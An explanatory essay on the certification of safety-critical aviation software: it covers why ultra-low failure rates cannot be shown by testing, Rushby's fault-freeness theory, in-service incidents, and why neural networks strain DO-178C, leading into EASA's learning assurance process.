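Suppose a program fails at a constant average rate of *r* times per hour. The probability that it runs for *t* hours without failing is then e^(−rt). A tester who has seen no failures wants to rule out any rate of *r* or higher. If the true rate were that high, the chance of *t* clean hours would be at most e^(−rt), so the tester keeps going until this chance falls to some small value *a*. The tester can then claim, with confidence 1 − *a*, that the rate is below *r*:

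e^(−rt) ≤ a, which means t ≥ ln(1/a) ÷ r

For 95% confidence, *a* is 0.05 and ln(1/*a*) is about 3. Showing that a failure rate is below one in a billion per hour therefore takes about 3 billion failure-free hours. That is about 340,000 years of continuous flight for one aircraft, or a thousand years for a thousand aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year. The target for major failure conditions is 1 in 100,000 per hour, which takes about 300,000 failure-free hours to show. A hundred aircraft flying 3,000 hours each would reach that total in a year.

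These are the best cases. A single failure raises the requirement from about 3/r to about 4.7/r, even if nobody changes the software afterwards. The inputs also have to resemble those in service, and somebody has to notice when an output is wrong.

### The case that nobody can demonstrate one in a billion

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli examined the obvious ways around this limit and rejected them.

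One way to estimate a program's failure rate is to fix each bug as it appears, record how the rate falls, and extrapolate. Butler and Finelli used data from six experimental programs. In one of them, the probability of failing on a given input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. But if a flight controller handles ten inputs a second and may fail on only one ten-hour flight in a billion, it can fail on only about three inputs in 10¹⁵. Even if the early trend continued perfectly, just finding the last bug that had to be fixed to reach that rate would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program.

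Testing faster than real time helps only with systems that receive inputs infrequently. If a system received one input a month and testers could check each in a tenth of a second, they would need 16 days. Flight controls receive ten or more inputs a second, so checking at that speed would save no time.

Another idea is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority output. Suppose each version is wrong once in a million executions and runs once a second. If the errors are independent, two versions will be wrong together about once in 100 million hours. If they are not, the system could fail as often as once in 100 hours. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of one program processed a million inputs and failed together much more often than independence would predict.

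More fundamentally, Butler and Finelli argued that tests can refute the assumption that software versions fail independently, but can't confirm it at the very low failure rates that matter. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and two fail together once in 10 million hours. A century of testing would probably reveal no joint failure. An engineer who took this as proof of independence would think the system was several hundred times more reliable than it is.

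Littlewood and Strigini pointed out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993) that some inputs are hard for everybody, so separately developed versions may fail together on those inputs even if the teams had nothing in common. This weakens the case for the rule that lets two independent level B components replace one at level A, even though the two must have separate requirements.

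Littlewood and Strigini calculated how confident an observer can be in software that has not failed during testing. If the observer starts with no opinion about the failure rate and sees t₀ hours without a failure, the probability of another *t* hours without one is t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t). After 1,000 hours without a failure, the observer can give the software an even chance of running for another 1,000 hours without failing and about a one-in-a-million chance of running for another billion.

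A developer's good track record gives an observer less reason to trust its new software than one might expect. If a method has succeeded on all *n* projects so far, and the observer had no earlier opinion of it, the probability that it succeeds on the next is (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2), or 92% for ten projects. The formula applies only if the new project resembles the old ones, and there is no accepted measure of how similar two pieces of software are.

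They thought DO-178 set a very low failure probability and then, because nobody could prove that a developer had achieved it, accepted "some other, insufficient method of certification". They preferred to design systems so that safety did not depend on software being that reliable. Guidelines for the British nuclear industry, for example, did not let anyone assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands.

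Eighteen years later, Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, thought the message still held, though they denied having set one numerical limit for all software. Cheaper computing had made very long simulated tests possible, but the doubt was now whether anyone could trust the simulator and the method of judging its outputs. They also objected to people who used their argument to defend DO-178B by reasoning that if nobody can demonstrate the number, it must be right to certify without it. They thought it better to admit that confidence before deployment is limited and to treat the decision as one about acceptable risk.

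### Confidence that there are no faults

DO-178C requires more evidence of correctness for software that could contribute to more severe failure conditions. Rushby argued that more evidence should mean a lower failure rate because assurance raises the probability that the software is perfect, meaning that it will never cause a safety failure, however long it runs. Perfection is judged against what the requirements should have been, so MCAS, which did what its requirements specified, was correct but not perfect.

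He developed the idea with two of DO-178's critics. In the theory of Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, *p* is the probability that the software is free of dangerous faults, and *q* is the probability that it fails on a given flight if it does have one. The probability of *n* flights without a failure is then:

p + (1 − p)(1 − q)ⁿ

The second term shrinks towards zero as the number of flights, *n*, grows, but the first does not depend on *n*. If *p* is 0.99, there is at least a 99% chance that the whole fleet never has such a failure, even over a billion flights. So if assurance can justify a high *p*, it can support a prediction that no feasible amount of testing could.

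Passengers will also want some protection in case the software does have a fault. Nobody knows *q*, so the theory uses conservative Bayesian inference, in which the assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports and then calculates the worst prediction consistent with them. Here the worst *q* is low enough for the test flights to have missed the fault but high enough to cause a failure later. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) gives a formula for this case, which the table applies to an aircraft that has completed 1,000 test flights without a failure.

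| Further flights | Worst-case chance of no failure if *p* was 90% before the tests | Worst-case chance of no failure if *p* was 99% before the tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 97.4% | 99.7% |
| 9,000 | 92.9% | 99.3% |
| 99,000 | 90.5% | 99.1% |

By the last row, the test flights provide almost no benefit. Rushby and colleagues suggest that past flights should make up at least a tenth of the total, which seems to imply flying 100 million times before certifying an aircraft for a billion flights. They answer that certification doesn't have to cover the whole life of the type at once. The test flights only have to provide enough evidence for perhaps the first six months of service, when there are few aircraft. Those six months then provide evidence for the next six with a larger fleet, and so on. If each stage multiplied the total by ten, six stages would lead from 1,000 flights to a billion.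 If the software fails along the way, regulators can ground the fleet while engineers fix the fault.

Rushby and colleagues call this the first scientific explanation of how software certification works. It fits industry practice, but it depends heavily on *p*, for which they had no measured value. They proposed two ways to estimate *p* and acknowledged that both had weaknesses. One was to ask certifiers how many of 100 systems that met a given group of objectives would ever fail because of a flaw in the requirements. The other was to count systems that had never failed in service.

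An assessor without strong initial confidence needs much more evidence. In one of Salako and Muhammad's examples, an assessor starts by treating every failure probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely. To be 99% sure that the software will handle its next 46 demands, the assessor must see it handle 4,602 without a failure. A more cautious assessor, who specifies only how much probability lies in each of three ranges and assumes the worst within them, must see 46,861. If the software fails once, the totals rise to 9,229 and 52,320.

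Even the cautious figure assumes that the tests are independent. According to *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), if the tests may be correlated and the other evidence is weak, a conservative assessor's confidence can eventually fall as successful runs accumulate. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) studied safety monitors for self-driving cars. They found that a failure log that doesn't separate missed dangers from false alarms can lead to dangerously optimistic claims, even when the assessor tries to use it cautiously.

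A high *p* therefore has to come mostly from examining the design. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) start from the same premise for AI in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, arguing that very high confidence requires thoroughly understanding how the critical components work internally as well as testing them.

### The service record

The record of incidents is less favorable to the process than the absence of crashes. In August 2005, a Malaysia Airlines Boeing 777 flying from Perth to Kuala Lumpur pitched up without warning, climbed about 3,000 feet and slowed almost to a stall. One of the accelerometers that track the aircraft's motion had failed years earlier, and the software had stopped using it. When a second one failed, a software error caused the system to start using the first again. The pilots disconnected the autopilot and returned to Perth, and nobody was hurt.

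In October 2008, Qantas flight 72, an Airbus A330 cruising towards Perth, twice pitched nose-down, injuring more than 100 people, some seriously. One of the aircraft's three air-data units had been sending false spikes in the angle of attack. The software had a filter for bad readings, and a lecture by Rushby (2009) describes how such a filter can fail. If a reading strays too far from the median of the three, the software ignores it and uses an earlier value for 1.2 seconds. If a first spike starts that period and a second is present when it ends, the second gets through and the software reacts to a danger that does not exist.

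In a third case, mentioned in Rushby's 2011 paper, an aircraft retracted its leading-edge slats during take-off because of false signals that the thrust reversers had unlatched. Slats give the wings extra lift at low speed.

None of these aircraft crashed, but their programs had flown far less than a billion hours when they failed. Rushby's rough guess was that recent aircraft software as a whole fails about once in 10 million hours, or more often. He also found that essentially all the known failures came from faulty requirements and none from programming errors. The 737 MAX accidents fit that pattern. They end the record of no crashes due to software if the standard is perfection in Rushby's sense, but not if it is correctness.

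This suggests that DO-178C is effective at making code match its requirements, since mismatches rarely seem to cause trouble in service. But the evidence is one-sided because companies do not publish their internal data. Outsiders learn about a flaw only after it causes an incident, and they can't tell how many errors each DO-178C activity caught before then.

### How much credit belongs to the process?

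Rushby tried to separate the contribution of the level A process from that of testing. He treated the failure rate as the probability that software is imperfect multiplied by the probability that imperfect software fails. Developers claim no credit under DO-178B for the enormous amount of testing they do on complete systems and aircraft, but he thought it plausible that this testing kept the second probability below 1 in 1,000. If the overall rate is about 1 in 10 million, the first probability need only be about 1 in 10,000. On these figures, the level A process accounts for a factor of 10,000 and the testing for another 1,000. He admitted taking shortcuts, such as mixing rates per hour with probabilities per demand, and none of the inputs was measured.

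Testing can also catch the kind of flaw that DO-178C tends to miss. Rushby's lecture describes the X-29, an experimental aircraft with one airspeed probe on its nose and two on its sides. The software used the nose probe's reading as long as it was within a wide margin of the other two. At low speed, a failed nose probe reading zero would still have been within that margin, and the aircraft would have gone out of control. Engineers found this flaw in a simulator. If the requirements specified that margin, checking the code against them would not have revealed the flaw.

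There is little direct evidence that higher levels, or MC/DC in particular, find more of the dangerous errors. In their 2011 article, Littlewood and Strigini complained that after decades of use there was little hard evidence that the practices in such standards work. Nobody collected figures on how often "proved" properties turned out to be false. Part of the difficulty is that level A and level B software both fail so rarely that researchers would need an enormous number of flight hours to tell their failure rates apart. Butler and Finelli noted that experiments can compare methods only on much less reliable software, and the method that does better there may not do better at a failure rate of one in a billion hours.

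Rushby thought MC/DC might help by exposing unintended code and by forcing people to write detailed requirements. Tests written from the requirements can't reach full coverage unless the requirements are nearly as detailed as the code. If he is right, a study that counted only the bugs found in testing would underrate MC/DC.

Whether a software failure becomes an accident depends on other safeguards. On the Malaysian and Qantas flights, trained pilots recovered control. Redundant equipment handles many failures before the pilots have to. Rushby also credited thorough accident investigation, the small number of experienced companies that build aircraft systems, and manufacturers such as Boeing and Airbus that supervise their suppliers closely. He worried that outsourcing to firms without that experience would show how much the record had depended on these factors. He also cited a historical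 trend of flight software doubling in size every two years. If the number of faults per line stays the same, failures should increase with it.

### Did aviation succeed at the first attempt?

A new airliner carries passengers from its first day in service, so its developers can't rely on crashes to reveal dangerous software faults. They have to find those faults, or avoid making them, before any passenger boards. Most airliner types have never had a catastrophic software failure.

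But few airliners are first attempts in the relevant sense. Rushby observed that passenger aircraft are all fundamentally similar and that major innovations come 10 or 20 years apart, which leaves time for the lessons of one generation to reach the standards for the next. A new design also puts few people at risk at first, because test pilots fly it before passengers do and only a few aircraft enter service initially. Many of the failures the industry learned from were survivable, as on the Malaysian and Qantas flights. Even after fatal failures, the industry could investigate and carry on.

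Learning from problems in service works only if somebody acts on the first warning. The 737 MAX had been carrying passengers for about a year and a half when Lion Air flight 610 crashed. Regulators let the fleet keep flying and grounded it only after the Ethiopian crash more than four months later.

The theory of Rushby and colleagues allows for both kinds of success. Assurance provides enough confidence to begin operating the system, and experience then provides most of the protection against faults that assurance missed. If the system could not recover from its first serious failure, experience is of little use, and safety depends almost entirely on *p*, which nobody has measured.

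## Why does a neural network not fit DO-178C?

DO-178C relies heavily on people checking what other people wrote, from the requirements down to the code. Nobody wrote the numbers that determine a neural network's behaviour, and a reviewer learns very little from reading them. Much of the standard still works for neural networks, but problems arise between the requirement and the code. How much they matter depends on the software's assurance level.

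### A network with three neurons

Suppose a manufacturer wants software that estimates how much runway an aircraft needs to land. The simplified requirement is 1,000 metres at 50 tonnes, plus 10 metres for each extra tonne and 20 metres for each knot of tailwind. A headwind makes no difference. The software must work from 50 to 70 tonnes, with headwinds of up to 20 knots and tailwinds of up to 15.

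A programmer could write this in a few lines and link each line to part of the requirement. Instead, engineers train a small network on examples of landings. Its two inputs are *m*, the tonnes above 50, and *t*, the tailwind in knots, which is negative for a headwind. Each of its three neurons multiplies the inputs by numbers called weights, adds a constant, and changes any negative result to zero. The output is a weighted sum of the three results plus a constant. The whole network consists of 13 numbers. Real training would not produce such round ones as these:

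| Part of the network | Calculation | 60 tonnes, 5-knot tailwind | 60 tonnes, 10-knot headwind | 70 tonnes, 15-knot tailwind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First neuron | 30 − *m* − *t* | 15 | 30 | 0 |
| Second neuron | −*t* | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Third neuron | *t* + 20 | 25 | 10 | 35 |
| Output, in metres | 1,100 − 10 × first + 20 × second + 10 × third | 1,200 | 1,100 | 1,450 |
| Correct distance, in metres | From the requirement | 1,200 | 1,100 | 1,500 |

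The network's estimates are exactly right for tailwinds of up to 10 knots, the strongest in its training examples. At 70 tonnes with a 15-knot tailwind, its estimate is 50 metres too short.

### Weights that trace to no requirement

The rule that a headwind makes no difference holds only because the effects of three neurons cancel. For each extra knot of headwind, the first and third neurons each take 10 metres off the estimate, and the second adds 20. None of the 13 numbers implements the rule by itself, and the first and third neurons also help to calculate the effect of a tailwind.

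An engineer can work this out for 13 numbers. For a network of realistic size, *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, 2022) assumes that mapping the weights to specific functions is practically impossible. The developer therefore can't link each requirement to the part of the design that implements it, which DO-178C requires.

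The error at 15 knots comes from the first neuron, which reaches zero when *m* and *t* add up to 30 and cannot go lower. In ordinary software, such a limit would have been a derived requirement for the safety assessors to consider, but nobody reported this one because nobody had decided on it.

Engineers can "prune" a neural network by deleting the weights that affect its output least, which is roughly equivalent to removing unneeded code. *AFE 87* (Redman, Ward and Carrico, 2020), an aviation industry study of machine learning, notes that pruning can often remove more than 90% of a network with little effect on its performance. But the remaining weights are no easier to link to a requirement.

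### Full coverage from one test

The link from the numbers to the source code is easy to check, because the code only does arithmetic. A loop goes through the neurons, multiplying and adding, and a single "if" sets negative results to zero.

The first landing in the table executes every statement in that loop. The "if" comes out true for the second neuron and false for the other two, so this one test also achieves decision coverage. Since the "if" has only one condition, the test achieves MC/DC as well. The test passes and achieves full coverage by all three of DO-178C's measures, but it does not detect the error at 15 knots.

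The test would also miss much larger mistakes. If someone changed the second neuron's weight in the output from 20 to 200, the test would still pass, because that neuron's result is zero in a tailwind. But in a 10-knot headwind, the estimate would be 2,900 metres.

The same happens with large networks. Dmitriev and colleagues cite an experiment in which one randomly chosen input executed all of a network's code. In ordinary software, different behaviour usually means a different path through the code, so an untested path may indicate an untested or unintended function. A network takes nearly the same path every time, and differences in its behaviour come from the weights.

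DO-178C has a category for files, such as configuration tables, that influence a program's behaviour without changing the program. A developer could try to put a network's weights in this category, but would then have to verify all the behaviour that results from them. Dmitriev and colleagues consider such verification practical for small, simple tables and impossible for a large network.

The last link, from source code to the aircraft's computer, mostly still holds for a neural network. Engineers usually train a network on much more powerful machines than the one that runs it in flight. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer warn in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that this move can introduce subtle differences. Developers can look for them by running the same inputs on both machines.

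### When the data are part of the specification

The landing example has a formula to check the network against, but engineers are more likely to want a network for tasks where nobody can write one. Redman and colleagues ask what the specification would be for recognising a pedestrian or a car. A developer can require a network that finds runways to be right in a certain share of images, but the images and the labels people gave them largely define what "right" means. Gabreau, Pesquet-Popescu and Kaakai (2021) called this a change of paradigm in *EUROCAE WG114*, a talk by leaders of the committee writing a standard for machine learning in aviation. They listed the role of data sets in the specification as an open question.

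If the data set were the whole specification, nobody could show that it was wrong. The landing network agrees perfectly with its training examples, and its error is visible only because a separate, written requirement covers tailwinds of 15 knots. Redman and colleagues concluded that a training set is not an adequate substitute for a specification, since it may be incomplete and may not represent the inputs the system will meet. US rules require equipment to work as intended in all foreseeable operating conditions, which for a camera include snow, fog, changing light and a scratched lens.

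Reviewers who check the data by eye can miss differences that affect a network's answer. A change to an image can be too small for people to notice and still make the answer wrong.

### What the industry's own reviews concluded

AFE 87 was a project of the Aerospace Vehicle Systems Institute (AVSI), a research body based at Texas A&M University. Its members included Airbus, Boeing, Honeywell, NASA and the FAA. They reviewed more than 150 papers and found little research on assuring the safety of machine learning. They thought it might be impossible for a machine learning system to meet all of DO-178C's objectives, particularly those for low-level requirements, implementation, integration and verification.

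They concluded that existing guidance is "necessary but insufficient". Developers should still follow it, but it needs additions. They expected the first learned systems in commercial aviation to be frozen models.

Redman and colleagues also pointed out that manufacturers may have to rethink the redundancy around a neural network if they have less confidence in it. Manufacturers often run the same program on several computers in case one breaks down. This is acceptable only because they trust the development process to have removed the program's errors.

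The project considered the Overarching Properties, an alternative to DO-178C that the FAA was developing. Under it, a developer would argue that the specified behaviour is what people want, that the system implements it correctly, and that anything extra in the system does no unacceptable harm. This fits networks better because it doesn't prescribe how to make the argument, but Redman and colleagues thought the argument would be no easier to make.

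SAE International and EUROCAE set up a joint committee, G-34/WG-114, in 2019. In spring 2021 it published a gap analysis comparing the existing software, hardware and system standards with the way engineers typically develop machine learning. SAE International issued the analysis as *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (AIR6988, 2021), and EUROCAE issued it as *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Safety-Related Systems Statement of concerns* (ER-022, 2021). Besides the problems of specification and traceability, the committee's concerns included insufficient training data, unintended behaviour that conventional tests may not find, and results that designers and users can't explain. It also saw a difficulty in connecting a component that developers describe in probabilities to conventional systems that do not allow for such uncertainty.

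According to Warwick's *Standards Developers Identify Concerns, Next Steps For Certifying AI*, the conclusion was that existing standards are not adequate for certifying safety-critical AI. Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for Leonardo, Airbus and Collins Aerospace, give a milder account, in which both reviews found that traditional methods are not sufficient on their own. Their account is closer to what AFE 87 recommended.

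### Why the problem grows with the level

Level D requires little evidence about a program's internals, so it is the easiest level for a network to meet. Dmitriev and colleagues went through the Level D objectives one by one and argued that a developer could meet all of them with existing methods, as long as the network doesn't learn in service.

In one scheme, engineers train the network while designing the wider system, then hand it to the software team as a detailed design. DO-331, the supplement to DO-178C for model-based development, already lets programmers write code from a mathematical model this way. The trained network then counts as the software's low-level requirements, and level D has no objectives for those. The high-level requirements are ordinary text, so people can review them and write tests from them.

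Such tests would probably find the landing network's error, because a tester who followed the written requirement would be likely to try 70 tonnes and a 15-knot tailwind, which are both at the limit. The FAA and Collins Aerospace have already agreed on how to show compliance for a level D network that recommends cruising altitudes.

Level C has objectives for low-level requirements, and reviewers can't meet them by reading a network. Dmitriev and colleagues think that running the network on test data could satisfy many of the verification objectives but would not solve the problems of traceability and coverage. In *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, Werner (2026) still regards traceability from the intended operating conditions to the network as a key challenge.

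Some of the requirements that levels B and A add are of little use for a neural network. These levels require stricter coverage measures, but a single test of the landing network satisfies all of them. They also require more independent checking, but a second reviewer is no better able than the first to tell what a given weight is for. Other objectives, including those for planning, configuration management and quality assurance, carry over to networks at every level.

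Testing cannot supply the missing assurance at these levels. Redman and colleagues cite Butler and Finelli's argument for this, and add that developers have to assume a learned component will sometimes make mistakes. Reviewers can also examine the design and code of ordinary software, but there is little for them to examine in a network. The first version of the committee's planned standard, known as ED-324 or ARP6983, was to cover only levels C and D because the members had not agreed on guidance for A or B.

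The same network can fall on either side of this line. Luettig, Akhiat and Daw (2024), in *ML meets aerospace*, describe one that measures current and voltage to identify the type of LED connected to an aircraft's computer. They assign it level D for cabin lighting and level A for emergency lighting.

### The case for interpreting the existing standard

Some objections to networks do not apply to the frozen ones that aviation is considering. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) argues that DO-178C assumes deterministic software, which always produces the same output from the same input, and that AI systems may break this assumption even when the model is fixed. Its example is a system that picks outputs partly at random, as chatbots usually do when choosing words. The landing network has no random step, so it will give 1,450 metres for the third landing every time. Testers can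 therefore repeat any test, and engineers can put the network under configuration control like any other program.

Engineers can also analyse a small network completely. Each neuron is either at zero or above it, and for each combination of these states the network reduces to a simple formula. Three neurons have at most eight combinations, and only three of those combinations occur within the required weights and winds. The formula matches the requirement exactly in two of them, and in the third the estimate is too short by 10 × (*m* + *t* − 30) metres. The analysis covers every landing in the required range, and it finds the error without anyone having to guess where to test.

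The number of combinations of active and inactive neurons grows too fast to check each one separately. A network with 300 neurons has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, a number with 91 digits. Reluplex, a tool designed for networks of this type, avoids most of that work by solving for many combinations together, and researchers have used it to verify safety properties of 300-neuron networks for a collision-avoidance system. Redman and colleagues reported in 2020 that newer tools were hundreds or thousands of times faster, but that nobody had yet shown they worked on real systems. Networks that process images are far larger, and even one that reads handwritten digits may have 630,016 neurons.

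With such tools, an engineer could argue that DO-178C needs only a new interpretation for small networks. Its formal methods supplement already accepts proofs in place of many tests, and a proof that covers every input serves much of the purpose of structural coverage. Dmitriev and colleagues claim only that level D needs no new regulations, and leave the higher levels to future work. Their position on level D is close to that of the gap analyses, since AFE 87 also favored keeping the existing standards and adding to them.

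Faster tools would not be enough to verify a runway finder, because a proof needs a precise statement to prove. Engineers can prove that the landing network matches a formula, or that a collision-avoidance network never gives a particular bad command in a particular situation. They could also prove that slightly brightening a given picture does not change the runway finder's answer. But they can't prove that the answer is right, because nobody can write down, pixel by pixel, which images contain a runway.

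## How does learning assurance work?

Learning assurance is a planned set of actions to show that engineers have found and corrected the errors in a data-driven learning process, and that the trained model works on inputs that were not in its training data. EASA's March 2024 concept paper describes it in detail, but the paper is guidance and not yet a binding rule. The developer declares the conditions in which the model must work, shows that the data cover those conditions, and measures how often the model is wrong on data kept back for testing. The developer does not have to link each requirement to particular weights.

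One of the paper's worked examples is a runway finder designed by Daedalean, a Swiss start-up. A camera on the nose of a small aircraft sends images to a neural network, which locates the four corners of the runway. Ordinary software then calculates how far the aircraft is from the correct descent path, and a display shows the pilot the result. The system does not control the autopilot.

### The W-shaped process

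Engineers often draw conventional development as a V. They work down the left side from the system's requirements to the code, and up the right side from tests of the code to tests of the whole system. Learning assurance joins two Vs into a W. On the first V, engineers work down from the requirements through the data to a trained model, then up as they verify it. On the second, they convert the model to run on the aircraft's computer and verify it again there. The usual standards, such as ARP4754B, still cover the top of the W, where engineers work on the whole system.

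| Step | Work on the runway finder | Evidence | Objectives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning and requirements | State the function, the conditions of use and the accuracy needed | Learning assurance plan, reviewed requirements | DA-01 to DA-09 |
| Data management | Collect, label, clean and divide the images | Records of each image's origin, label checks, analysis of gaps | DM-01 to DM-07 |
| Preparation for training | Choose the type of network, the training method and the acceptable error | Reasons for each choice, limits on the expected error in service | LM-01 to LM-04 |
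| Training | Adjust the weights and compare candidate networks | Training curves, results on the validation images | LM-05 to LM-07 |
| Verification of the trained model | Run the chosen network on test images and difficult cases | Test error, stability and robustness results | LM-08 to LM-15 |
| Implementation | Convert the network and program it for the aircraft's computer | Effect of each change, ordinary software evidence | IMP-01 to IMP-05 |
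| Verification on the aircraft's computer | Repeat the tests there, including with the real camera | Comparison with the trained model's results | IMP-06 to IMP-11 |
| Check of the verification itself | Confirm that the data and tests covered the declared conditions | Coverage analysis | DM-08, LM-16, IMP-12 |
| Verification of requirements | Test the network as part of the complete system | System test results | DA-10 |

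Engineers often return to an earlier step, for instance to collect more images after poor test results. Configuration management and quality assurance apply throughout, and the developer has to keep the images, labels and data-processing tools under configuration control as well as the model.

### Declaring the conditions of use

The runway finder's intended function is to guide a pilot to a hard-surface runway in daylight and good visibility. Daedalean described the whole system's operating conditions by altitude, descent angle, sideways distance from the approach path, distance to the runway, time of day and weather. For the network, it added brightness and contrast, which affect the camera's images. The permitted ranges of these parameters form the network's operational design domain.

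The network's domain may be narrower than the system's. If the network does poorly in light rain, the engineers can leave rain out of its domain, but the system must then detect rain and stop giving guidance. The developer must report these added limits to the people responsible for the safety assessment, as DO-178C requires for derived requirements.

The domain takes over much of traceability's role. A reviewer follows each requirement to the data instead of to the code. For example, a requirement to work in the late afternoon becomes a range of times in the domain and then a requirement on the data. The reviewer follows that to a set of late-afternoon images with records of their sources, and finally to the network's error on late-afternoon test images. The landing-distance network described earlier would have failed this check because its training examples did not include the strongest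 tailwinds.

This is weaker than tracing requirements to code. It can show that the data included a condition and that the network performed well in it, but not which weights are responsible or what else those weights do. It also relies on people to list the right conditions. If nobody thinks of a road running parallel to the runway, checking the data for gaps will not reveal the omission. EASA therefore wants specialists in both the aircraft system and the model to review the domain, and the developer to reassess it after testing.

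### Turning a safety target into an accuracy target

Pai (2025), a researcher at NASA's Ames Research Center, expects learned components, unlike ordinary software, to need a probability target as well as an assurance level. A frozen network always gives the same answer to the same image, but the mix of images it will see is unpredictable, so its error rate can be treated as a probability. In *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, he notes that current guidance does not explain how to derive a model's accuracy target from the system's safety target, and he works through an example.

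In the example, a camera system warns pilots who are taxiing towards a "No Entry" sign. A missing warning is a minor failure condition, so its probability is limited to 1 in 1,000 per flight hour. After this limit is divided among the possible causes, the learned component may fail to confirm a sign in at most 2 in 10,000 taxi operations.

The network examines 12 images while there is still time to stop, and the software confirms the sign if the network finds it in at least six. The component therefore fails if the network misses the sign in seven or more. If it misses the sign in any one image with probability *p*, and the misses are independent, the probability of failure is:

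Σ C(12, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, for i from 7 to 12

C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose which *i* images are the misses. The result reaches the limit of 2 in 10,000 when *p* is about 12.4%. Pai set the requirement at 10%, for which the formula gives about 1 in 20,000. So a network that misses one sign in ten can be good enough for a system that is allowed to miss only one in 5,000, provided the network's misses are independent.

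### Collecting and judging the data

For the runway finder, people mark the four corners of the runway in every image. Mistakes in these labels are dangerous because the labels define the right answer. If the labellers always mark the painted threshold instead of the end of the pavement, the network will learn the same mistake and pass its tests. Daedalean used several independent labellers, had reviewers check a statistical sample of the labels, and compared the labels with other data sources.

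The developer then has to show that the data are complete, meaning they cover the whole domain. The developer can do this by dividing each parameter into ranges and counting the images in each combination. The runway finder has eight parameters. With ten ranges each, there are 100 million combinations, so 100,000 images would leave at least 99.9% of them empty, although many of those would be impossible or unimportant.

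For the final check, EASA suggests evaluating performance across all pairs of parameters. If eight parameters are each divided into ten ranges, their 28 pairs give 2,800 combinations, which 100,000 images could plausibly cover. This is the nearest equivalent to structural coverage, and it also has gaps. A network may fail when the sun is low, the runway is wet and the aircraft is too high, even if it does well with any two of these. A list of parameters also cannot describe everything in an image, and EASA considers it impossible to codify all possible backgrounds.

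The Machine Learning Application Approval project (MLEAP) looked for better methods. It was a two-year, EU-funded project by Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the company Numalis (EASA, 2024), and it covered representative data, generalisation and robustness. One method it examined reduces each sample to two or three numbers and plots them. Empty areas in the plot may indicate missing data. Another uses entropy, a measure of complexity, to find regions that probably need more examples. The project found that developers must judge completeness case by case with several methods, and that this usually takes extensive work by experts. There is no figure for completeness comparable to 100% statement coverage.

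The data must also be representative, which means that conditions appear in the proportions expected in service. Standard statistical tests can check this for parameters such as altitude. For whole images, Daedalean and EASA proposed a separate program that estimates the probability that an image belongs to the domain. This program is relatively easy to test because nobody has to mark the runway corners in the images first.

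Completeness and representativeness can conflict. If 1% of approaches take place in haze, a representative set of 100,000 images contains only 1,000 hazy ones. Engineers may want ten times as many to train and test the network properly, but the overall error rate on the enlarged set would no longer match the rate expected in service. To estimate that rate, they would have to weight the results or keep a separate representative set.

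### Splitting the data and training the network

Engineers divide the images into three sets. The training program uses the training set to adjust the weights. Engineers use the validation set to choose among candidate networks, and they save the test set for the final measurement. If they use the test results to improve the network, the test set may no longer be valid, because they have begun to fit the network to it.

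Daedalean had a separate group create the test set, and nobody labelled it until the test phase. The company also included runways that were not in the training set, because otherwise the network could have scored well by remembering particular airports. EASA expects stricter separation for more critical systems.

The results of training can depend heavily on chance, such as which images are in the training set. Daedalean therefore trained the network several times on different subsets and checked that the results were similar. The chosen network must be frozen, because the guidance does not cover models that keep learning in service.

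A developer may also start from a model that somebody else has trained. The developer then has to check whether the model's original purpose and domain match the new ones, and identify and deactivate any unneeded functions. The concept paper lists no method for deactivating them, and it is hard to see how a developer could do so inside a large network.

### What a test result implies about service

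Suppose the finished network is wrong on 1% of 100,000 test images. If the images are independent and come from the same mix as those in service, Hoeffding's inequality limits how far this measurement is likely to be from the true error rate. For *n* images, the probability that the two differ by more than *ε* is at most 2e^(−2nε²). Setting that probability to *δ* and solving for *ε* gives:

ε = √(ln(2/δ) ÷ 2n)

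For 95% confidence, *δ* is 0.05, and with 100,000 images *ε* is √(3.69 ÷ 200,000), or about 0.004. The true error rate is therefore within about 0.4 percentage points of the measured one, between 0.6% and 1.4%. Pai used the same formula to calculate that his sign detector would need 26,393 images for 99.9% confidence in a margin of 1.2 percentage points, half the gap between 10% and 12.4%.

These error rates are per image, while the safety targets are per flight hour. A camera that takes ten images a second produces 36,000 an hour, so an error rate of 1% means 360 wrong answers an hour. Even if the network made no errors on the 100,000 test images, we could only conclude from the formula for failure-free testing, with 95% confidence, that it is wrong on fewer than 3 images in 100,000. That still allows about one wrong answer an hour, and the limit for a hazardous condition is one in 10 million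 hours. Showing by testing alone that wrong answers are that rare would require the network to process about a trillion independent images without an error.

The software can compare each answer with the ones before and after it and reject one that doesn't fit, so a single wrong answer need not mislead the pilot. This check can fail when several answers in a row are wrong, and errors on video often occur that way. Two frames a tenth of a second apart are nearly identical, so if glare hides the runway in one, it probably hides it in the other.

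At ten frames a second, 100,000 frames are less than three hours of video, or about 83 approaches of two minutes each. If the network tended to be right or wrong for a whole approach, the test would contain only 83 independent samples, and the margin would be 15 percentage points, not 0.4. The true margin is probably in between. The sign detector has the same weakness. If whatever hides the sign in one image hides it in all 12, the system misses one sign in ten, which is 500 times the limit.

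Similar frames can also make the measured error too low. Brat, a NASA researcher, explains in *Are we ready for the first EASA guidance* that if engineers scatter the frames of one video between the training and test sets, the network is tested on images very close to those it trained on. His group assigned whole blocks of video to one set or the other and discarded the frames at the edges of the test blocks.

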